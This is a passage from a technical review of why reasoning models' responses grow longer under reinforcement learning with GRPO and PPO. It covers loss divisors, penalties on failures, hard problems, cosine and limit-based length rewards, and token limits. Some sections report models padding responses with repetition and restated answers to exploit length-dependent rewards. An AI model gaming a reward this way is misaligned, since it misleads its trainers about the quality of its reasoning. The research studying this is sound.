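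The proof holds all earlier tokens fixed, so it leaves out the penalties on tokens that continued a wrong answer. Those penalties make stopping more likely. Han and colleagues count both effects. In their calculation, the stop-token advantages sum to zero across a group because each response has exactly one stop token and the group's advantages sum to zero.

A high failure rate therefore does not by itself push the group toward longer responses, which leaves only the effect of selection. Truncated responses push toward shorter ones, because they usually count as wrong and contain no stop token. Dividing the loss by response length upsets the balance between stop tokens, but this effect belongs to the loss-divisor explanation.

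When every attempt fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the theorem does not apply. Fatemi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four OlympiadBench problems, and both the reward and the policy loss stayed at zero. Responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, whereas they had grown with PPO.

The paper suggests that shorter responses incurred a smaller KL penalty. That explanation is incomplete if the reference model was the starting model, because the penalty has no gradient until something else has moved the policy away from the reference.

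PPO's failure mechanism therefore cannot explain the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO.

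## Hard problems in the training mix and their effect on easy ones

GRPO gets no reward signal from problems the model never solves, such as the olympiad problems that Fatemi and colleagues used. But when the model solves a problem one time in eight, GRPO penalizes the seven or so failures that come with each success, and those penalties may lengthen responses. GRPO's update also gives hard problems extra weight, and what the model learns from them can change how it answers easy ones.

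### How failed attempts could prolong a search

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *e3* that penalizing failed attempts teaches a model to search for longer within a response. The penalty moves some of the failed response's probability to continuations the model has rarely or never written. It also moves some probability from the stop token to words such as "Wait", which start another check or attempt where the response would have ended. If the extra attempt succeeds, training reinforces the whole longer response, and the model becomes more likely to chain attempts and checks.

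Trying again helps little unless the model checks answers more reliably than it finds them. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and the model always recognizes a success, it solves the problem within ten attempts 65% of the time.

Setlur and colleagues tested this condition with Llama-3.2-3B. In the Countdown puzzle, checking whether an equation reaches the target is easier than finding one. Responses to Countdown got clearly longer during training, and accuracy rose as the team raised the token limit from 512 to 2,048. In five-digit multiplication, checking a product takes about as much work as computing it, and response length fluctuated well below the limit. The team then fine-tuned the model on multiplication solutions written by other models, which included checks of the intermediate steps. After that, reinforcement learning lengthened its responses. The fine-tuning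 also gave the model long solutions to imitate, so selection among them could also have contributed to the increase.

To measure what wrong answers contribute, the team compared GRPO with GRPOMask, which leaves wrong answers out of the update. Both used a token-mean loss, so dividing by each response's length cannot explain a difference between them. The models trained for 90 steps on Countdown puzzles with five numbers, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens. With GRPO, responses grew longer and contained more attempts. With GRPOMask, length and the number of attempts levelled off, and accuracy was worse. On mathematics problems, the number of checks declined under GRPOMask. In multiplication, leaving out wrong answers made little difference to the number of checks unless the team had first taught the model to check.

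*e3* reports lengths for a toy model in which the policy repeatedly chooses among 100 actions and a stop action. The policy earns a reward of 1 if it picks the one correct action, and 0 if it stops first or makes 100 choices without success. GRPO raised the average length from 15 choices to 45. Length then fell because the policy had found the correct action and could pick it directly. With GRPOMask, neither length nor reward rose.

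The toy model is weak evidence about language models. At the start, stopping is about 3,000 times as probable as choosing the correct action, so GRPOMask has almost no successes to learn from. The toy model's loss also averages over the choices in each attempt, which reintroduces the length divisor. In the simplified model with a constant stop probability, penalizing every attempt equally leaves the stop probability unchanged on average, but dividing each penalty by the attempt's length lowers that probability. The divisor could therefore have caused some of the growth from 15 to 45.

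### Training on right or wrong answers alone

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained models on only right answers, only wrong answers, and both. Responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got steadily shorter when it learned only from right answers and longer when it learned only from wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that rewarding right answers favours the most efficient route to them, while penalizing wrong answers doesn't encourage brevity.

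Neither half of that explanation holds in general. In the parity experiments described earlier, models that trained only on their right answers switched from short answers to long ones, because the long ones succeeded more often. The claim about wrong answers also conflicts with a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a problem. Averaged over the model's responses, the updates from rewarding right answers and from penalizing wrong ones are

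$$\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla p,\qquad -\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\nabla(1-p)=\nabla p$$

On average, rewarding right responses and penalizing wrong ones produce the same update, so they have the same effect on length. Suppose a model that has written an answer stops there half the time and continues the other half. It is right 10% of the time when it stops and 30% of the time when it continues. In 100 attempts, 5 of the right responses stop and 15 continue, so rewarding them favours continuing by 10. Of the wrong responses, 45 stop and 35 continue, so penalizing them also favours continuing by 10.

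GRPO's advantages weight right answers by $1-p$ and wrong answers by $p$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are right. When a model solves a problem one time in eight, wrong answers make up seven-eighths of the responses but only an eighth of the average update. Leaving them out should therefore matter little on hard problems and much more on easy ones. GRPOMask removes a larger share of the update as accuracy rises, which could slow learning and explain part of the plateau. Slower learning cannot explain why response lengths moved in opposite directions in Tang and colleagues' runs.

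The cause of that difference must lie in features of real training that the calculation leaves out. These include the division by response length (if the code includes it), chance in small groups, the optimizer, and clipping when training takes several steps on the same batch. Clipping limits how quickly a rare token in a right answer can become common, so training on right answers alone may mostly reinforce what the model already writes. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that increasing the reward for improbable tokens in right answers raised the model's entropy, while increasing it for probable tokens made entropy fall faster.

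Setlur and colleagues also prove, for their toy model, that if the most probable choice is wrong, an update that penalizes a failure will raise entropy with a probability at least as high as that of the choice itself. The theorem covers individual updates, not their average effect. Penalizing a rare wrong choice can lower entropy, which offsets some of the increase.

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both right and wrong answers while multiplying the advantages of one kind or the other by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Responses got shorter when right answers had more weight and longer when wrong answers did. The effect depended mainly on the ratio of the two weights, so doubling the weight of right answers had much the same effect as halving that of wrong ones. These runs are stronger evidence than the one-sided runs, some of which broke down. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without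 working through the problem when it trained only on right answers, and it eventually wrote garbled text when it trained only on wrong ones.

Mu and colleagues found that models trained only on wrong answers depended more on responses longer than 8,192 tokens than models trained only on right ones did. To check the effect of the length divisor, they repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter model's runs with Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO, which does not divide by response length. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the evaluation limit drops from 32,768 tokens to 8,192.

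| Loss | AIME 2024, wrong only | AIME 2024, right only | AMC 2023, wrong only | AMC 2023, right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −5.3 | −3.8 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Without the length divisor | −4.9 | −3.7 | −4.2 | −2.6 |

The gap between the two kinds of training shrank by about a fifth on AIME 2024 and by more than a quarter on AMC 2023. The divisor may therefore account for part of the effect of wrong answers, but probably not most of it. The differences are small and are only an indirect measure of length.

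Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, compared several algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. PSR-NSR gives every right answer an advantage of 0.1 and every wrong answer an advantage of −1, so it penalizes even groups in which every attempt failed, which GRPO ignores. It produced the longest responses at evaluation, while those from PPO, GRPO and DAPO steadily shrank. Training with PSR-NSR sometimes collapsed.

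### How much a hard problem counts

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. Without it, the average update is the gradient of the success rate, $\nabla p$, for every problem. With it, the update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The table gives the resulting weights for three solve rates in a group of eight.

| Solve rate | Standard deviation | Weight on the success-rate gradient | Weight relative to a half-solved problem |
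|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.331 | 3.02 | 1.51 |
| 4/8 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 7/8 | 0.331 | 3.02 | 1.51 |

A one-point gain in success rate on a problem the model solves one time in eight therefore counts as much as a 1.5-point gain on a problem it solves half the time. The effect is larger at extreme success rates. With one success in a group of 64, the weight is 8.06, about four times that of a problem solved half the time.

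Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation for a group of eight. For one success in eight, Nan and colleagues therefore give an advantage of 2.47 for the success and −0.35 for each failure, instead of 2.65 and −0.38, but the relative weights stay the same.

The division cannot change whether a problem lengthens or shortens responses, so it affects average length only by giving some problems more influence than others. If hard problems lengthen responses, their extra weight should add to the growth. But problems the model nearly always solves gain the same extra weight, and the rare failures on them may be unusually long. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, so if it is very long, it can push strongly toward shorter responses.

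Mistral's comparison of ways to scale advantages, described earlier, showed no significant difference in how length grew.

Hard problems need not have long solutions. Every four-number Countdown puzzle takes three operations, but Park, Kaur and Arora found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) that some arrangements of those operations are harder than others. Their smallest model's answers were right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a combination of the other three. The second arrangement requires the model to commit to a division before it works out the divisor. Longer responses to hard problems may therefore contain more attempts rather than longer derivations.

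### When easy problems drop out of training

Problems that the model always solves provide no training signal in GRPO, and many developers discard them. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) argues that this filtering leaves mostly medium and hard problems, which need longer reasoning, and that keeping moderately easy ones limits response length. In GRPO, an easy problem can have this effect only while the model still sometimes fails it.

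Filtering can also raise average length just by changing which problems are averaged. In Nan and colleagues' comparison, DAPO, which discarded solved problems, produced longer responses during training than the methods that kept them, but its responses to a fixed set of test problems got shorter.

To find out whether training on hard problems changes the answers to easy ones, researchers need to follow the same easy problems throughout a run, as Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*.

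### The length-scaling tax

Wan and colleagues use the term "length-scaling tax" for extra length on problems the model already solves, without a matching gain in accuracy. At one training step, they sample 32 responses to each test problem and select the problems that the model solves almost every time. They keep this set fixed and measure it at other steps. If they selected a new easy set each time, harder problems would enter it as the model improved and raise the average response length.

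The tax compares the average length $L$ on the frozen set with a reference $L^\star$, the shortest average at any saved step where accuracy on that set met the required level:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{L-L^\star}{L^\star}$$

For example, on 23 problems that the model solved in all 32 attempts at step 1,000, the reference was 854 tokens and the final model averaged 1,016, a tax of 19%. Because the reference is the lowest of many measurements, random variation alone would make the tax slightly positive. Comparisons between runs that use the same reference are less affected by this bias.

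The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The test problems came from AMC 2023, AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. Accuracy and average response length both rose over the whole test set, as in many earlier studies. At steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the team also picked out the problems that the model solved at least 87.5% of the time and kept each group as a fixed set of easy problems. On all five sets, accuracy stayed roughly stable while responses kept getting longer.

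#### Why hard problems can change easy answers

When the model solves an easy problem in all eight attempts, its advantages are zero. The update then comes almost entirely from harder problems, but it changes parameters that the model uses for every problem. Let $s$ be a point in an answer to an easy problem and $a$ a possible next token. For a small update, the change in that token's log-probability is approximately

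$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\approx\eta\,\rho\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ is the share of hard problems in the batch, and $g$ is their average update direction. The product on the right is zero only if the parameter changes that help on hard problems have no effect on this token. If training on hard problems makes "Wait" more probable after a first result, the same parameter changes are likely to make it more probable on easy problems too. Training on easy problems doesn't correct this, because the longer answer is still right and still has an advantage of zero.

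The formula shows that training on hard problems can affect the length of easy answers, but not whether it makes them longer or shorter. Hard problems that shortened responses could shorten easy answers in the same way. The direction has to be measured, and it can depend on the training set. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, for example, reversed a decline in length by adding mathematics problems.

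#### Harder problems and larger token limits

To test the effect of difficulty, Wan and colleagues trained another model only on problems that the base model had solved in at most four of eight attempts. They also varied the token limit. The table gives the tax on two of the frozen sets, and the gain in accuracy over the base model on all test problems.

| Training problems | Token limit | Step | Tax, set frozen at step 0 | Tax, set frozen at step 100 | Accuracy gain (points) |
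|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,096 | 240 | 21.0% | 16.3% | 9.1 |
| All | 8,192 | 240 | 25.5% | 37.4% | 9.7 |
| All | 4,096 | 400 | 42.9% | 43.4% | 11.8 |
| Hard only | 4,096 | 400 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 11.8 |
| All | 4,096, then 8,192 from step 300 | 400 | 33.7% | 39.2% | 12.6 |

Training only on hard problems raised the tax from 42.9% to 53.9% on the problems the base model could already solve, and by 10 to 13 points on the other four sets. Accuracy rose by 11.8 points with either training set, so the model trained only on hard problems did not give longer answers to easy ones merely because it had learned more.

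The comparison does not show why hard problems lengthen responses. The team used a sequence-mean loss, and hard problems produce more wrong answers, so the length divisor could have contributed. Removing easy problems also removed any pressure toward short answers that came from the easy problems the model still occasionally failed. A second experiment makes it less likely that the divisor alone explains the tax. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a token-mean loss to answer research questions by searching over several turns, and the tax still reached 42.3% on the problems the model could solve at the start of training.

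Setting the limit at 8,192 tokens from the start more than doubled the tax on the set frozen at step 100, and the run began to collapse around step 250. Raising the limit at step 300 instead led to a lower tax and a slightly larger accuracy gain than keeping it at 4,096. After further training with the higher limit, the accuracy gain reached 15.0 points and the tax on the step-0 set was 31.4%. Responses in this run were longer overall, especially on hard problems, but responses to easy problems grew more slowly.

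Hard problems can also shorten responses if the token limit is too tight. Setlur and colleagues trained models with a limit of 8,192 tokens on easy problems alone and on an equal mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. The mixture led to overly short solutions. Long searches that hit the limit counted as failures, even if they might have succeeded with more tokens, so training discouraged them. On a similar mix of test problems at the same limit, the model trained on the mixture scored 58.9%, against 54.3% for the model trained on easy problems alone. On AIME 2025 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model trained on easy problems alone did better.

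#### What the extra text contains

Wan and colleagues examined 5,824 responses to the 26 problems in an easy set frozen at step 100. As responses grew longer, words that express hesitation, checking or self-correction became much more frequent, and so did repeated pairs of adjacent words. Word pairs tend to repeat more in any longer text, so the increase in repetition partly reflects the added length. The increase in checking is more informative because the model already solved these problems reliably without it.

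*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* examined a model's internal features after training it on a single problem at a time. Hard problems lengthened its responses and strengthened two features linked to wordy connecting phrases. Easy and medium problems weakened both features. The paper concludes that the longer responses resembled reasoning but reflected filler more than calculation. Each result comes from training on one problem, so it may depend as much on the particular problem as on its difficulty.

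#### Shorter easy answers, longer hard ones

If the extra length on easy problems is a side effect, it should be possible to remove it without losing accuracy. Wan and colleagues tried this with Length Self-Distillation. When the model solves a problem in all eight attempts, their method trains the model to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher, a running average of the model's own recent versions. The method uses the ordinary reinforcement learning update for all other problems. The table compares the method's highest-accuracy version with three alternatives, on the easy set frozen at step 100 and on the remaining test problems.

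| Training | Easy accuracy | Easy tokens | Hard accuracy | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 98.2% | 997 | 32.9% | 2,329 |
| Self-distillation on solved problems | 99.1% | 859 | 34.2% | 2,511 |
| Self-distillation on random problems | 89.7% | 895 | 9.8% | 2,007 |
| Distillation from the original base model | 94.9% | 691 | 18.7% | 1,323 |

With self-distillation on solved problems, answers to easy problems became 14% shorter and answers to hard ones 8% longer, while accuracy rose slightly on both, so at least 14% of the text in the easy answers was unnecessary. The same kind of distillation on randomly chosen problems did serious damage, so the benefit depended on choosing problems the model had already solved. Including problems the model solved only six or seven times in eight also lowered overall accuracy, from 41.9% to as low as 39.3% at step 1,750.

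In the search task, the method reduced the tax from 31.4% to 13.7% on a set frozen at step 50, and accuracy rose from 29.5% to 30.7%. A length penalty that was stronger on easier questions cut the tax further, to 1.2%, but accuracy fell to 22.6%.

Within the same run, longer responses can therefore be useful on hard problems and a side effect on easy ones. The evidence for the side effect is stronger, because the team shortened easy answers without making them less accurate. On hard problems, longer responses went with higher accuracy, but no run changed only their length. For example, distillation from the base model shortened hard answers and nearly halved their accuracy, but it also limited what else the model learned.

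## Rewards and token limits that depend on length

Selection, the loss divisor and penalties for failure could each lengthen responses when the reward depends only on correctness. But in many training runs the reward also depends on length. Some developers add terms that favour or penalize long responses, and almost every run has a token limit, so answers still unfinished at the limit count as failures. An increase in length during such a run is weak evidence about how a reward for correctness alone affects length.

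### The cosine reward

The best-known length term began as an attempt to control response length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long responses from another reasoning model, then trained them with PPO and a reward of 1 for each right answer. Responses grew until many hit the token limit, and accuracy then fell, at times almost to zero. The runs used $\lambda=1$, so a fading reward cannot explain the growth. They also used OpenRLHF, one of the codebases in which Liu and colleagues found the division by response length, so that division may have contributed.

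The team replaced the plain reward with one that follows three rules. Right answers score more than wrong ones, short right answers score more than long right ones, and long wrong answers score more than short wrong ones. The third rule was meant to make the model reason for longer when it was unlikely to be right. For a response of $L$ tokens, below a limit of $L_{\max}$, the reward is

$$R=r_L+\frac{r_0-r_L}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

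Here $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ is the reward just below the limit. In most of the experiments, as responses got longer, the reward for a right answer fell from +2 to +1 and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. Any response that reached the limit scored −10. The table gives the rewards for the usual limit of 14,336 tokens.

| Response length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
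|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | +2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just below 14,336 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

This reward can favour longer answers even when length makes no difference to accuracy. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ at every length, and let $s=\frac12(1+\cos(\pi L/L_{\max}))$, which falls from 1 to 0 as the response gets longer. The expected reward is

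$$p(1+s)-10(1-p)s = p+(11p-10)\,s$$

When $p$ is below 10/11 (about 91%), the factor $11p-10$ is negative, so the expected reward rises with length until the response reaches the token limit. On a problem the model solves half the time, going from 3,584 to 7,168 tokens raises the expected reward by about 1.6. The model would have to become 15 percentage points more accurate to gain as much while staying at 3,584 tokens.

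Yeo and colleagues found that, as a result, after enough training the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the team counted as a sign of trying another approach. The upward pressure on length was greater when training accuracy was low, as the calculation predicts. When the team subtracted 0.05 from the reward of tokens in any repeated 40-token sequence, responses got shorter and test accuracy rose, so some of the earlier length was filler.

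Even so, length was more stable with the cosine reward than with the plain one, probably because the penalty for hitting the limit was so large. In another setting, right answers earned more for being longer, from 0 up to +10, and length grew explosively. With the penalties for wrong answers held fixed, responses were longer when right answers earned 5 to 6 than when they earned 9 to 10.

Both of those last settings have the same 91% threshold, so the threshold does not explain the difference between them. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid risk. An answer of near-zero length has a positive expected reward only if the model is right more than 62.5% of the time in the first setting and more than 50% in the second. Normalization could also contribute, because a wider gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers makes the length term a smaller share of the rescaled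 advantage.

*Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, reports that responses gradually got longer with the same kind of reward and takes this as a sign of more thorough reasoning. But among wrong answers, longer ones get a higher reward whether or not they are more thorough.

### A penalty near the token limit

*DAPO* uses a length term that can only reduce the reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, write it as

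$$S=\begin{cases}0, & L\le L_T-L_C\\[2pt] \dfrac{L_T-L_C-L}{L_C}, & L_T-L_C<L\le L_T\\[6pt] -1, & L>L_T\end{cases}$$

The penalty starts $L_C$ tokens before the threshold $L_T$, reaches its full size at the threshold, and applies equally to right and wrong answers. If $L_T$ is 16,000 and $L_C$ is 4,000, a response of 12,000 tokens loses no reward and one of 14,000 loses 0.5. The penalty cannot make responses longer, but it can offset other pressures that do. If responses level off at around 12,000 tokens in such a run, the penalty may be the reason.

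### Phi-4-reasoning-plus

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that looks like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus with 90 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, starting from a model fine-tuned on responses from OpenAI's o3-mini. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 63.1% to 78.0%, and responses across the reasoning benchmarks became about 1.5 times as long. During training, response length correlated strongly with accuracy on AIME.

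The reward, however, depended on length:

$$R_{\text{right}}=0.5+0.25\,(1+\cos\pi\rho_+),\qquad \rho_+=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\max(L-25{,}600,\,0)}{6{,}144}\right)$$

$$R_{\text{wrong}}=-0.5-0.25\,(1+\cos\pi\rho_-),\qquad \rho_-=\min\!\left(1,\frac{L}{3{,}702}\right)$$

A right answer scores 1 up to 25,600 tokens, and its score then falls to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. A wrong answer scores −1 at length zero and −0.5 at 3,702 tokens or more. A response with no stop token also scores −0.5. The final reward combines this score with a smaller penalty for repetition.

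The length term can create a training signal where a plain correctness reward gives none. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, seven of them longer than 3,702 tokens and one 1,851 tokens long. The seven long responses score −0.5 and the short one −0.75. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the long responses have an advantage of +0.38 and the short one −2.65, the same advantages that a plain correctness reward would give if the seven long responses were right and the short one wrong.

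Wrong answers lengthened faster than right ones in this run. Abdin and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward, which may explain only part of it. The reward for wrong answers is flat above 3,702 tokens, so it cannot have favoured an answer of 15,000 tokens over one of 5,000. Its direct effect depends on how many wrong answers were shorter than 3,702 tokens. The loss was also divided by response length, which favours long wrong answers. A response that reached the token limit also scored no worse than any other long wrong answer.

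The correlation between length and accuracy is therefore not evidence that responses grew longer spontaneously. The developers had built in a preference for longer wrong answers, the loss contained a second such preference, and length and accuracy both changed with the number of training steps. Longer responses also did not bring higher accuracy on calendar planning, logical satisfiability, mazes or spatial maps. A second run without the length term, and a third without the divisor, would show how much each contributed to the growth.

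### How a token limit can reverse selection

A token limit affects response length even when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model's short answers to a problem are right 50% of the time, and its long ones would be right 60% of the time if they could all finish. Without a limit, selection should favour long answers. Now suppose a third of the long answers hit the limit and score 0, and right and wrong answers are equally likely to be cut off. Only 40% of long answers then earn the reward, so selection favours short ones.

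In the simplest form of training, which keeps the right answers and retrains the model on them, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) without the limit and by 0.8 with it. If half of the answers are long at first, five rounds raise their share to 71% without the limit and lower it to 25% with it. Long answers become less common if the limit cuts off more than one in six of them.

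The reversal depends on which answers the limit cuts off. If all of the unfinished answers would have been wrong anyway, long answers still earn the reward 60% of the time and there is no reversal. The longest answers usually fail more often, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in the example.

Yeo and colleagues saw signs of this pressure in their runs with the plain reward. The share of responses exceeding the limit rose and then levelled off below 100%, which they interpret as the limit acting as an implicit length penalty. Raising a limit removes the pressure, which may be one reason responses grew further after DeepSeek doubled its limit.

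### Leaving unfinished answers out of the update

Some developers exclude truncated responses from the update instead of scoring them as failures. The table shows both rules applied to 60 long and 60 short answers from the example. The last two columns show the total advantage of the long answers and of the short answers, without division by the standard deviation.

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Total advantage, unfinished scored 0 | Total advantage, unfinished left out |
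|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 24 | 16 | 20 | −3.0 | +2.4 |
| Short | 30 | 30 | 0 | +3.0 | −2.4 |

Leaving out the unfinished answers makes the update favour long answers again if the baseline comes from the 100 finished answers. It also does so if the code computes the baseline before dropping the unfinished ones, with totals of +6.0 for long answers and +3.0 for short ones.

The change also removes any reason to finish. Let $f$ be the probability that a response finishes and $q$ the probability that a finished response is right. With unfinished responses scored 0, the average update follows the gradient of $fq$, the overall success rate. With unfinished responses left out and the baseline taken from the rest, it becomes

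$$\nabla(fq)-q\,\nabla f=f\,\nabla q$$

The update trains the model to be right when it finishes, but doesn't directly train it to finish more or less often. A response that would have been wrong receives no penalty if it runs past the token limit.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, using a target length of about 4,000 tokens and a sampling limit of about 16,000. A response scored 1 if it was right and within the target, and 0 otherwise. They left different kinds of response out of the update. "Long" in the table means above the target, so most of these responses could still finish within the sampling limit.

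| Left out of the update | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Responses shortened to fit the target |
| Long right answers | Longer and more accurate responses on the benchmarks than with nothing left out |
| All wrong answers | Length collapsed and the model stopped reasoning |
| Long right answers and short wrong ones | Similar collapse |
| All long answers | After about 200 steps, the model began writing long answers, nearly all of them wrong |

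The last row fits the formula if "finishes" is replaced with "stays within the target". The update no longer penalized long answers, and the model gradually began writing them. In the two runs that collapsed, every short answer in the update had a reward of 1 and every long one had a reward of 0. This made the covariance between length and reward strongly negative, regardless of how length was related to correctness.

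Length also collapsed when training used only the harder problems, with nothing left out. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of right answers, which let the length penalty dominate the training signal. Setlur and colleagues found a similar result when they trained on mixed problems with a tight token limit.

### Changing the length bias of a learned reward

Most of these experiments change several things at once. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how strongly the reward depended on length while keeping the starting model, problems, token limit and optimizer the same. The reward was the score of a frozen PPO critic, used in place of the answer checker.

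The critic's scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, but they also favored shorter responses. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between length and score was −0.43. The team estimated how the score fell with length and subtracted that trend fully in one run, partly in two others and not at all in a fourth. They measured each correction's strength as the spread it created within a group of responses, relative to the gap in score between right and wrong ones.

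| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in response length | Responses at the limit by the end | AIME 2026, peak | AIME 2026, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 5% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 23% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 26% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 97% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

As the correction increased, the change in response length went from a clear decrease to a clear increase. Responses also grew by 33.4% in a fifth run, which used the full correction with GRPO-style advantages, so the growth did not depend on PPO's way of computing advantages. The runs lasted for different numbers of steps, which may exaggerate the trend but is unlikely to explain the switch from shrinkage to growth.

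Removing the bias against length probably made answers longer, instead of keeping their length steady, because the team estimated the trend from answers to many different problems. Part of that trend probably reflected how hard the problems were, so subtracting all of it can overcorrect when GRPO or PPO compares answers to the same problem. The reward then favours longer answers.

Two controls support the conclusion that the reward caused the changes. In the first, the team applied a threshold to the corrected score to give a reward of 1 or 0, so scores further above the threshold earned nothing extra. Length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. In the second, they used PPO with an ordinary answer checker, and length stayed flat. That run used a token-mean loss, which avoids dividing by each response's length, $\lambda=1$, which keeps the reward from fading, and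 a single update per batch, which avoids clipping. However, its starting model had already been through 700 steps of PPO, and more than a quarter of its responses hit the token limit, which could have held back further growth.

In the run with the full correction, most of the extra text was not new reasoning. By step 250, a response stated its answer 68 times on average, up from 1.8 at the start, and 91% of responses never closed their reasoning section. Exact repetition stayed at about 1%, so a penalty on repeated sequences, like the one Yeo and colleagues used, might have missed most of the extra text. Earlier in the run, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose temporarily to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak with the ordinary checker. Length and the rest of the reward changed together, so the experiment cannot show whether longer responses caused the gain.

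### How much length can go before accuracy falls

If accuracy gains depend on longer responses, a penalty that removes the extra length should remove the gains too. Li, Lou and colleagues tested this with a method called GR³, which multiplies the reward of each response by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha L/\bar L}$$

where $\bar L$ is the average length in the group. With their setting of $\alpha=0.33$, a right answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so the model cannot earn anything by being brief and wrong. The table compares GR³ with plain GRPO and other penalties after 800 steps, all starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The "relative penalty" compares a right answer's length with the group average and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's lengths.

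| Training | AIME 2024, accuracy | AIME 2024, tokens | MATH500, accuracy | MATH500, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Threshold at 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Threshold at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Relative penalty, weak | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Relative penalty, strong | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
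| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

On MATH500, the lower threshold removed 75% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the harder AIME problems, GR³ removed 32% with no loss of accuracy, but the 8,000-token threshold removed 48% and lowered accuracy by six points. Easy problems therefore allow a larger share of tokens to be removed without losing much accuracy, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' results.

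How short responses can safely get depends partly on the kind of penalty. On MATH500, the lower threshold and the weak relative penalty led to nearly the same length, but accuracy differed by more than ten points. Li, Lou and colleagues explain that on easy problems a model's responses are about the same length, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. The model then leaves out steps it needs.

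They also varied $\alpha$. At 1.0, responses were much shorter, but accuracy improved less over the starting model. Below 0.33, responses got longer with little or no consistent gain in accuracy.

On MATH500, plain GRPO lengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. GR³ shortened responses from 3,994 to 1,764 tokens and raised accuracy to 94.0%. The length added by GRPO was therefore unnecessary for accuracy on these problems, as was much of the length present before training. On AIME 2024, plain GRPO raised accuracy from 52.4% to 57.1% while shortening responses from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens.

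These experiments measure how useful the extra length is, but they don't show what caused it. Both starting models already wrote long responses, so they had more to cut than a base model would. The results also depend on when accuracy is measured. When Wu and colleagues trained with several length penalties, responses first shrank quickly, from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 in one example. With one of the penalties, accuracy measured with a 32,000-token limit fell during this phase, then recovered after length had levelled off. Stopping at the low point would have led to an overestimate of how much length the model needed.

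## When accuracy rises and length does not

In several recent runs without a length penalty, accuracy rose while responses stayed the same length or got shorter. A correct explanation of why responses grow should depend on some condition that these runs lack.

### A mathematics run with flat length

In *Where and What to Reward?*, researchers at the University of California, Riverside trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 competition problems, rewarding only correctness. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.8%, while response length stayed close to the base model's 466 tokens.

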